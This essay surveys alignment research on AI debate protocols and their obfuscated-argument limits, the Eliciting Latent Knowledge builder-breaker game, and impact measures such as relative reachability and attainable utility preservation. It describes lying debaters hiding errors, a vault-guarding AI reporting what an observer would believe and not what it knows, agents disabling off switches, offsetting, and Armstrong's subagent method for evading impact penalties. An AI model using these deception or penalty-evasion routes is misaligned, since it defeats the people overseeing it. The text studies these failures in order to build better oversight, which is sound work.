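An AI system may also reach a conclusion through an argument much shorter than any a person could follow. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that the version a person could follow can be too long for the system to produce. For example, if that version has the cube of the number of steps in the system's own argument, a million steps become 10¹⁸. The original form of debate was attractive because it seemed to offer a way to check such a long argument by exploring only a small part of it.

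### Assigning probabilities

Prover–estimator debate, from 2025, is meant to keep that advantage. Bob only assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims, so he no longer has to find the error. Alice then picks the sub-claim to debate next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

In the argument with 1,000 steps, Bob can give each step a probability of 99.9%. A dishonest Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't show that any of these numbers is wrong. The numbers are also consistent with one step being false, so her argument fails. But an honest Alice, whose steps are all true, can't reliably win either, because each of Bob's numbers is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points.

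Alice can win with an argument that tolerates more unsound evidence. Suppose her conclusion follows if at least 600 out of 1,000 pieces of evidence are sound, and 900 are. To maintain that the conclusion is false, Bob has to lower the average probability he gives each piece of being sound from 90% to below 60%, and Alice can easily find a piece whose probability he has set far too low.

The formal condition is *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not have a large effect on whether the conclusion is true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* contains two main theorems:

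- An honest Alice can always win if she can split the problem in a stable way into parts that she can solve.
- An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with a similar amount of computation to hers, even if her argument is unstable.

Alice therefore needs stability to get a true answer accepted, but Bob can get a false one rejected without it. This answers the objection that a liar can win by hiding an error, but it doesn't help an honest debater whose only arguments are fragile.

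Proofs that an approach works need as much checking as proofs that it cannot work. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of a sub-claim given the others, when it should have used the probability of each sub-claim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version of the paper contains the correction.

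### A simpler protocol

The guarantee for Bob also applied only on average over many questions, so a dishonest Alice could still win on a few. Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's strategy, which she could change.

In October 2026 Li and colleagues removed both weaknesses with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion depends too much on small errors and show this with a calculation. If he doesn't object, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they debate it.

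Suppose Alice claims that a majority of 99 papers support her conclusion, and names 66 that she says do. If her claim is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a 1 in 4 chance of picking one that doesn't. With three layers of sub-claims, he catches a lie about once in 64 debates. An honest Alice never loses, so they can repeat the debate, and 190 repetitions will expose a lie about 95% of the time. Bob needs to understand only how the sub-claims support the conclusion, not which of them are false.

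| Protocol | What the honest debaters need | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited computing power | Real debaters may not find a hidden error |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Enough time to write out and check every step | Many arguments are too long |
| Prover–estimator debate (2025) | A stable argument | Fragile true arguments lose, and some lies may win |
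| Li and colleagues (2026) | A stable argument | Fragile true arguments lose |

These repairs leave part of the objection unanswered. Barnes and Christiano noticed that experts often have good reason to be confident because they have seen many similar cases, not because they could prove their conclusions to a layperson step by step. An AI system may likewise know something from patterns in its training data. If it can't break that knowledge into sub-claims that people can judge, no method of debating sub-claims will help.

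### The limit for fragile arguments

The argument with 1,000 steps illustrates the proof of Li and colleagues' lower bound for fragile arguments. Suppose Bob and the judge together examine at most 100 steps. However they choose them, at least one step has at most a 10% chance of being examined. If that step is the false one, at least 90% of the time they will see exactly what they would have seen in an honest argument. To be right at least 90% of the time both when the argument is honest and when it has a false step, they have to examine at least 800 steps.

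The bound counts the steps that the judge and an honest Bob each examine. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge examines one step and Bob examines all of them. In practice, Bob might use a model that has learned to predict human judgments.

Li and colleagues call this a barrier and discuss ways around it. A protocol might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, or use human judgment in some way other than asking questions. They doubt that the method behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted to people, but they don't rule out another method.

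Fragile arguments also cause trouble with a single AI system. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that one prover cannot efficiently convince a judge of the result of every computation that consults an oracle, such as human judgment. This is again because the result may depend on every answer being right. Chen and colleagues then show that one prover is enough if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. If that fraction is 1%, their most efficient protocol for this case needs on the order of 100 answers.

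This makes debate look less special, because stable arguments may not need a second debater. Using one prover also avoids the assumptions that the two debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. But Chen and colleagues' method requires a complete description of the computation at the start, while debaters can work out sub-claims as they go.

Two other negative results concern secrecy and don't show that debate fails to find the right answer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers a debater who wants to convince the judge without revealing the evidence. It shows that if the honest opponent is efficient, an impossibility result for a single prover also applies to debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters can disclose information they shouldn't.

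### Limits on reaching agreement

Nayebi presents a different set of lower bounds as "limits to alignment itself, not merely to particular methods." In Nayebi's model, N agents, some human and some AI, start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. They succeed if, with high probability, their estimates of how well the true situation meets each objective end up within ε of each other.

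Nayebi proved that in some cases N agents with M objectives must exchange at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, whatever method of communication they use. With three agents and ε = 0.01, this is about 60 bits for one objective and about 60 billion bits for a billion objectives, ignoring constant factors. Nayebi concludes that people cannot give AI systems all human values in this way and should agree on a short list.

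The bound would apply to a series of debates meant to bring everyone's estimates together on a billion objectives. But an ordinary debate settles one question, and the judge only has to pick a winner. For a single objective and a few participants, the bound is so small that it rules out almost nothing.

Another of Nayebi's bounds also grows with the number of possible situations, which could be astronomically large. This bound usually doesn't apply to debates, because it covers only methods in which the agents first reach shared starting beliefs in a particular way and no single bit can shift anyone's beliefs very much.

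The agents in Nayebi's lower bounds also have unlimited computing power and no wish to deceive one another. Obfuscated arguments are a problem because a debater with limited computing power cannot find an error that a liar has hidden. Nayebi's bounds therefore don't show that debaters cannot overcome obfuscation.

### What experiments can add

Experiments have refuted the strongest claim against debate, that it never helps a weak judge. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had two AI agents take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

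Results from later experiments with language models are more mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger. That decline is a reason to worry about overseeing much more capable systems, though it doesn't show whether a better protocol's success rate would also fall.

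Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, whereas people can keep arguing for hours. Long, obfuscated arguments may therefore not appear in experiments yet, which limits what a good result shows about future systems. A bad result is hard to interpret too, since the honest debater may have lost because it couldn't follow the argument, rather than because the protocol favored the liar.

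### Builders and breakers

People can also look for failures without building anything. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, does this through a game between a *builder*, who proposes a way to train an AI system, and a *breaker*, who describes a plausible situation in which it would go wrong. The builder then changes the proposal, and the breaker looks for another failure.

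The main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system may know that a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph in front of the camera, and its owners want it to tell them. A builder proposes training it on questions whose answers people already know. A breaker replies that it might learn to answer whatever a person watching the camera would believe. It would then answer correctly throughout training but wrongly after the theft. The builder suggests penalizing complicated ways of answering, since predicting a person's beliefs is complicated. The breaker replies that reporting what the system knows might be even more complicated.

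This is a quick way to find weaknesses, because the breaker needs only a coherent story. If the builder can't answer the story, the proposal isn't guaranteed to work in a situation that nobody can rule out. This doesn't show that the situation is likely, so a proposal that loses the game may still work most of the time. The result also doesn't cover proposals that the builder hasn't made.

A counterexample is more informative if it defeats one proposal after another, especially for the same reason each time. Two examples are the system that answers as a person watching the camera would, and obfuscated arguments. Each suggests a property that failed proposals may share, which someone could try to turn into a theorem. Until someone does, the breaker has shown only that the proposals tried so far fail.

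### What a barrier theorem would have to say

The lower bound of Li and colleagues is a theorem about a large family of protocols, but it starts from a particular argument. If Alice can find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, the high cost no longer applies. A barrier theorem that justified giving up on debate would have to be about questions instead. It would have to describe a class of questions for which

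- an AI system with limited computing power can find the right answer;
- every argument for that answer that such a system can produce, and that people can judge step by step, is too fragile or too long to check;
- every protocol in a stated family, with a stated number of human judgments, therefore either rejects many right answers or accepts many wrong ones.

The question about RSA-2048 doesn't qualify. The dishonest debater has an argument nobody can refute, but the honest one has a short proof that the number isn't prime, so a protocol that requires short or stable arguments would let the honest debater win.

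The theorem would also have to specify whether the obstacle is the number of human judgments or the debaters' computing time. Li and colleagues count judgments, so their result needs no unproved assumption. A theorem based only on computing time would have to assume at least that P and PSPACE differ, which nobody has proved. If they were equal, polynomial-time debaters could play perfectly with a polynomial-time judge, and the 2018 theorem would apply to them.

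Even with such a theorem, people would need to know which real questions belong to the class. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough to check. To test that belief, researchers would have to take a set of important decisions, look for a stable argument for each, and record how often they find one.

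## Impact measures: an argument about all versions that was never proved

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued that no impact measure, whatever its design, can at once be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave an AI system useful. Critics of debate never stated a precise claim that covers every version of debate. Shah acknowledged that his claim was unproved.

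People want impact measures because nobody can list everything an AI system should avoid. An agent rewarded for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its way. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they would have to do the same for everything else in the room. An impact measure replaces those separate penalties with one general penalty for changing things.

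### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state of the world, s, with a baseline s′, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. In the simplest version, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

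d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over every state x and |S| is the number of states. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β × d, where β is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can stand in three places in a room, and a vase is either intact or broken, which makes six states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all six. After breaking it, the robot can reach only the three in which it is broken, so the penalty is 3/6 = 0.5. If crossing the room earns a reward of 1 and walking around the vase reduces that reward by 0.1, the robot walks around it when 0.9 > 1 − 0.5β, which means when β is above 0.2.

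With two vases there are 12 states. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, and breaking the second raises that to three quarters. An older measure checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It already gives the maximum penalty for breaking one vase, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the other.

Choosing a baseline turned out to be difficult. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent tries to prevent all changes, including those other people make. In one gridworld, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, and an agent with this baseline takes the sushi away.

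Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted solves this but leads to *offsetting*. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to match that baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a baseline in which the agent skips only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. This baseline avoided the bad behavior in all their main tests, but it can fail to penalize side effects the agent causes. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment would cause a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

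### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. The designer chooses some extra goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how much the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. If ∅ stands for doing nothing and R for the task reward, the agent's reward for action a is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

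where λ is the weight of the penalty.

For example, a robot stands beside a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. There are four extra goals, each worth 1: a painted floor, an unpainted floor, the robot inside the closet, and the robot outside it. If the robot does nothing, it can still achieve any one of them later, so the values add up to 4. Knocking over the bucket paints the floor and rules out only the unpainted floor, so the penalty is λ × 1/4. Entering the closet rules out painting the floor and being outside, so the penalty is λ × 2/4. If λ is 1 and the robot's task is to paint the floor, which earns 1, the robot nets 0.75 by painting and then stays out of the closet.

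The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off can achieve more by blocking the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, some agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for any change did not.

The most surprising result was that the extra goals could be random. In a gridworld where taking the shortest path permanently pushes a crate into a corner, five random goals were enough to make the agent take the longer path. Turner and colleagues argue that this works because many goals depend on the same things, so an action that ruins one usually ruins others. An agent that stays able to pursue random goals will then tend to stay able to pursue the right one, which lets designers correct a mistake later.

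### Results in a larger world

These gridworlds have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduces a harder test with billions of states. Its games are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. Wainwright and Eckersley thought both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large and changeable.

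In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single extra goal, generated automatically from random exploration. They measured side effects by how much an agent disturbed patterns of green cells that its task reward ignored. The table compares their agent with one trained the same way but without the method's penalty.

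| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a static world | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns in a static world with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Wainwright and Eckersley had guessed that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its task. These results refute that guess for trained agents, but it may still be true for agents that play perfectly.

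The penalty reduced side effects without eliminating them. In two of the static tasks, a cruder penalty on any change from the starting state prevented more side effects, but the agent earned less reward. Using four or eight extra goals instead of one gave worse results, which surprised Turner and colleagues. A large enough penalty made the agent stop moving. None of the agents tested could look for loopholes in the penalty, so the results are little evidence of how it would work on a very capable system.

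Researchers still use the idea of low impact, but not always as the main safeguard. It ranks fourth of five priorities in Nayebi's 2025 design for an agent that accepts shutdown.

### Shah's claim and Turner's reply

Turner first proposed attainable utility preservation online in 2018, with a list of properties that a good impact measure should have. Shah noticed that a fixed penalty of 1.01 for doing anything had every property on the list except being a natural concept. No plan in Turner's setup could earn more than 1, so an agent with this penalty would never act. The list did not require the agent to be able to do anything useful.

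Shah's broader claim was that no impact measure can have all of these properties:

- objectivity, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values;
- safety, meaning that it prevents every catastrophic plan;
- usefulness, meaning that the AI system can still do useful things.

It is easy for an impact measure to have two of the three properties. The fixed penalty of 1.01 is objective and safe, and a penalty of zero is objective and useful. A measure based on complete knowledge of human values could be safe and useful.

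Turner had a good reason to want objectivity. An impact measure is supposed to help if an AI system has learned the wrong values, and a measure that relies on those same values could fail along with them. Turner also argued that a reliable measure of *bad* impact would solve the whole alignment problem, since developers could build an agent that minimizes it.

Shah's claim covers every possible impact measure, and the standard for success is preventing every catastrophic plan. Shah acknowledged, "I certainly haven't proven this claim," and added that the argument was not strong enough that everyone should mostly believe it. The argument rested on a sense that impact and human values are too different for one to stand in for the other.

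Turner replied, "I'm one guy who worked on this for two months," and said that nobody should assume the result was the best possible formulation. Turner also thought that similar beliefs had held back earlier work on impact measures, and that people often can't tell whether something is impossible or they just don't see how to do it. Shah answered that the claim was about all formulations, not Turner's in particular.

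Both were right, but about different things. Two months of work by one person is a very short search, so flaws in the resulting formula are weak evidence about other formulas, by the Bayesian calculation for repeated failure. But Shah's claim didn't rest on the number of failures. It covered every measure, so it needed a reason that applied to every measure, and Shah had offered only an intuition. Neither the flaws in Turner's formula nor the hope of a better one could settle whether that intuition was correct.

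Shah then turned the claim into a request that anyone proposing an impact measure explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. This is a reasonable way to use an unproved claim. Barrier theorems similarly require new proofs to include something earlier methods lacked, but they also guarantee that a proof without it will fail.

One such explanation, from Turner, was that an agent with this penalty would avoid changing the chance that people shut it down, so it would avoid things they disapprove of. Shah replied that if this effect was strong, the method depended on human values and was no longer objective. The claim would then not cover the method, so the method's success would not refute the claim.

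### The subagent problem

Offsetting is weak evidence for Shah's claim, because changing the baseline fixed the form people had found. Stuart Armstrong described a more general problem in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The penalties depend on what the agent itself could do in the future, so the agent can build a second machine, a *subagent*, and let it do the work.

Suppose the extra goal is to reach a red button, which is worth 0.9ⁿ to a robot n moves away. A robot 8 moves away can attain 0.43. If it walks to within 2 moves of the button, it can attain 0.81, so its penalty, measured against never having acted, is 0.38. If it sends a subagent there, the robot is still 8 moves away and has no penalty. The subagent must not take orders from the robot, or the robot could attain more by ordering it to press the button.

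The baseline that skips only the latest action is even easier to evade. The robot programs the subagent to wait two turns and then do what the robot wanted done. Switching the subagent on doesn't change what the robot can attain, since the robot can still go to the button before the subagent moves. From then on the robot does nothing, which never carries a penalty.

One attempted patch calculates impact over several future steps, assuming that the robot follows a fixed plan. Armstrong answers that the robot can program the subagent to stay out of the way for as long as the robot follows that plan. The robot then departs from the plan, which frees the subagent to act. This trick fails if the calculation uses the robot's real plan, but according to Armstrong, the measure then becomes equivalent to a comparison with never having acted, and the robot can use the red button trick instead.

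Armstrong argued more generally that an agent can evade such a penalty by restricting its own future actions, with or without a subagent. This lets it become more powerful than the penalty was meant to permit, but not weaker. Armstrong therefore judged that subagents mostly neutralize attainable utility preservation, which is meant to limit power, but not relative reachability, which is meant to keep options open.

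A reader of Armstrong's essay considered dropping the comparison with inaction from the formula. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from getting better at the extra goals, because the formula treats people and subagents alike. The reader concluded that a robust measure would need to draw on details of its environment. Turner disagreed in the comments, pointing out that simple measures already worked in complex environments. They did work in SafeLife, but the agents there were not building other agents, so that result doesn't answer Armstrong's counterexample.

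Armstrong's counterexample applies to penalties on the agent's own future abilities, for several choices of baseline, but not to every impact measure. A measure could instead be based on what people are able to do, though Shah objected that an agent with that penalty would never help anyone.

### Two kinds of pessimism

In 2019 Turner asked other researchers why they were pessimistic about impact measures, and noted two possible reasons. They might think that nobody can build a good measure, or that a good measure would not help much. The table sorts the main objections from that discussion and the earlier ones by these two reasons.

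| Objection | Ground for pessimism | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent undoes its good work (offsetting) | Cannot be built | Use a different baseline |
| The agent acts through a subagent | Cannot be built | Several patches, which Armstrong evaded |
| A fixed penalty of 1.01 has almost every listed property | Neither, since it shows only that the list was incomplete | Add usefulness to the list |
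| Most physical changes, such as moving air molecules, don't matter to people | Cannot be built without human values | Include some information about values |
| Any action has large effects that nobody can predict, such as which children are born | Cannot be built | Count only predictable effects, though an agent might exploit this |
| A measure that includes enough about human values makes the measure itself unnecessary | Would not help | It may need less information than full alignment |
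| Preventing catastrophes still leaves smaller harms, so the system is unsuitable for ordinary work | Would not help | Use it only for tasks that justify the risk |
| Competing developers will weaken or remove the penalty | Would not help | Rules or agreements among developers |

The objections that an impact measure would not help could all be correct even if someone built a perfect one, so they are not evidence for Shah's claim. They may still be good reasons to work on something else. A researcher can doubt that any company would keep the penalty switched on without believing that impact measures are impossible.

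The objection about air molecules supports Shah's claim, because a measure that treats all physical changes alike would mostly measure changes nobody cares about. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure that is both useful and independent of human values is "probably not possible," and credited Shah with the point. But she didn't think a measure had to be independent of human values. Designers could give more weight to the options people care about, as long as this took less information than teaching an AI system all human values.

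Shah had worked on one way to get such information. An agent can learn something about people's preferences from the state of a room they use every day. If the room contains an intact vase, they have probably taken care not to break it. As with Thornley's theorems about shutdown, researchers who accept that several conditions conflict can choose which one to drop.

### How Turner's view changed

In 2018 Turner saw good reason to hope that the method could become safe for advanced AI, but did not claim that it already was. Turner would have been "quite surprised" if its central idea were wrong. By 2020 Turner preferred a version that penalizes an agent for becoming more able to achieve its *own* goal, because an agent that becomes more able to achieve other goals usually becomes more able to achieve its own too.

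This version relies on Turner's *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, roughly that AI systems with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because gaining power helps them pursue those goals. Assuming the conjecture is true, Turner put the chance that the ideal form of the method would prevent catastrophe at 85%. But Turner saw a "decent chance" that no simple, airtight formula would capture the ideal form.

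Turner was by then not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, mainly because of doubts about whether they would help. Developers under competitive pressure might cut corners, and a single developer who set the penalty too low could cause a disaster. Turner valued the research mostly for clarifying ideas such as power and impact. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combines this research with work on why agents seek power.

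Turner later added a warning to the 2018 proposal that it is a mistake to think of reward as an AI system's goal. Rewards change how a system behaves during training, but they don't necessarily make reward its goal. If that is right, a system trained with an impact penalty might not aim for low impact, however good the formula is. Turner became much less enthusiastic about impact measures, although nobody had proved Shah's claim.

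### Turning the claim into a theorem

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, came closer to an argument that would cover every measure. In his example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and the fastest way is to run through it, kicking a bucket of water into the pool. If any water will do, people can refill the bucket. If someone has balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring it takes a lot of work. If the water is the last bathwater of someone's late husband, nobody can restore it.

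Turner commented that there was no real risk in leaving the bucket alone. Armstrong answered that almost every action does irreversible harm by *some* standard, so a robot that avoided all such harm would do nothing. Krakovna summarized the problem in another comment, saying that without information about human preferences, a measure could penalize kicking a precious bucket and a worthless one equally. Turner called this summary cogent but saw a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure needs to do.

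Losing a bucket of water is not a catastrophe, so the example doesn't settle Shah's claim, but it does suggest a short theorem. The version below is an illustration and does not come from any of these researchers.

Suppose an environment has states, actions (including doing nothing), and rules for what each action leads to. A *symmetry*, φ, swaps some states with each other and some actions with each other, but keeps all the rules true and leaves the action of doing nothing unchanged. If an impact measure m(s, a) depends only on the rules, the swap cannot change its value, so m(φ(s), φ(a)) = m(s, a).

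*Theorem.* If a symmetry leaves the current state s unchanged and turns a useful, harmless action a into a catastrophic action b, then no limit on m allows a and forbids b.

*Proof.* Because φ(s) = s and φ(a) = b, we have m(s, b) = m(φ(s), φ(a)) = m(s, a). Any limit at or above this number allows both actions, and any lower limit forbids both.

Suppose an agent controls two switches that it can turn on but never off. One waters a farm and the other floods a town. If a model of the world records only which switches are on, it has four states, and swapping the switches is a symmetry. Turning on either switch leaves two of the four states reachable, so relative reachability gives both actions a penalty of 0.5. If the agent earns 1 for watering the farm, it does so when the penalty weight β is below 2. If a designer mistakenly gives it 1 for flooding the town, it floods the town under the same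 condition.

The theorem applies to relative reachability because the relative reachability formula averages over all states equally, so swapping states only changes the order of the sum. The theorem also applies to attainable utility preservation if the swap leaves the set of extra goals unchanged. If the goals are random, one switch may get a larger penalty by chance, but both switches are equally likely to get it.

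An approximate symmetry causes almost the same problem. Suppose the swap changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most ε at each step, and each extra goal gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step. The penalty measures the average change in attainable value, which can then differ between the two actions by at most 2γε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the per-step discount factor. With γ = 0.996, as in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, and an ε of one in a million, the difference is at most about 0.12, while attainable values can be as high as 250.

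### Where the theorem stops

The two switches look alike only because the model leaves out the people in the town. We can add one resident, who will stand in any of three places if the agent asks, and who dies if the town floods. The model then has eight states, since the farm is dry or watered and the resident is in one of three places or dead. Watering the farm leaves four of the eight reachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Flooding the town leaves two, for a penalty of 0.75. With β = 1.5, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for either action will water the farm but not flood the town, although the measure contains no information about human values.

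Adding details can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the farm has a pile of stones that the agent can arrange in ten ways, and watering the farm washes them away. The model now has 44 states. Watering leaves four of them reachable, for a penalty of 0.91, while flooding leaves 11, for a penalty of 0.75. Any β small enough to allow watering now also allows flooding. The real world contains people and many things like the stones, so the lack of an exact symmetry doesn't guarantee that a measure will work.

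Attainable utility preservation assumes that catastrophes differ from useful actions in a way that an agent can measure without knowing human values. If catastrophes usually come with large gains in the agent's power, they are not symmetric with useful actions that leave its power about the same.

To rule this out, Shah's argument needs the further premise that, for every objective measure, wherever people would want to use such an agent, some catastrophic plan has a penalty no higher than that of a plan the agent needs to be useful. Stated this generally, the premise is almost the same as the conclusion. Proving a theorem would require specifying what information the measures may use, such as the agent's ability to achieve various goals, and then showing that some catastrophic plans can't be distinguished from useful ones using that information.

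In one of Shah's examples, an agent designs a robot to care for elderly people, and people learn enough from the design to build a dangerous AI system. The agent's own abilities might be much the same whether it hands over this design or a harmless one.

Even a proof that such pairs exist would not refute Turner's conjecture. Shah's standard requires the measure to block every catastrophic plan, but Turner's conjecture is weaker and concerns which catastrophes an agent would have a reason to cause. A penalty on gaining power might remove that reason even if the agent could still cause a catastrophe with little penalty. An argument against the conjecture would need the premise that an agent with the wrong goal would still *prefer* some catastrophic plan despite the penalty.
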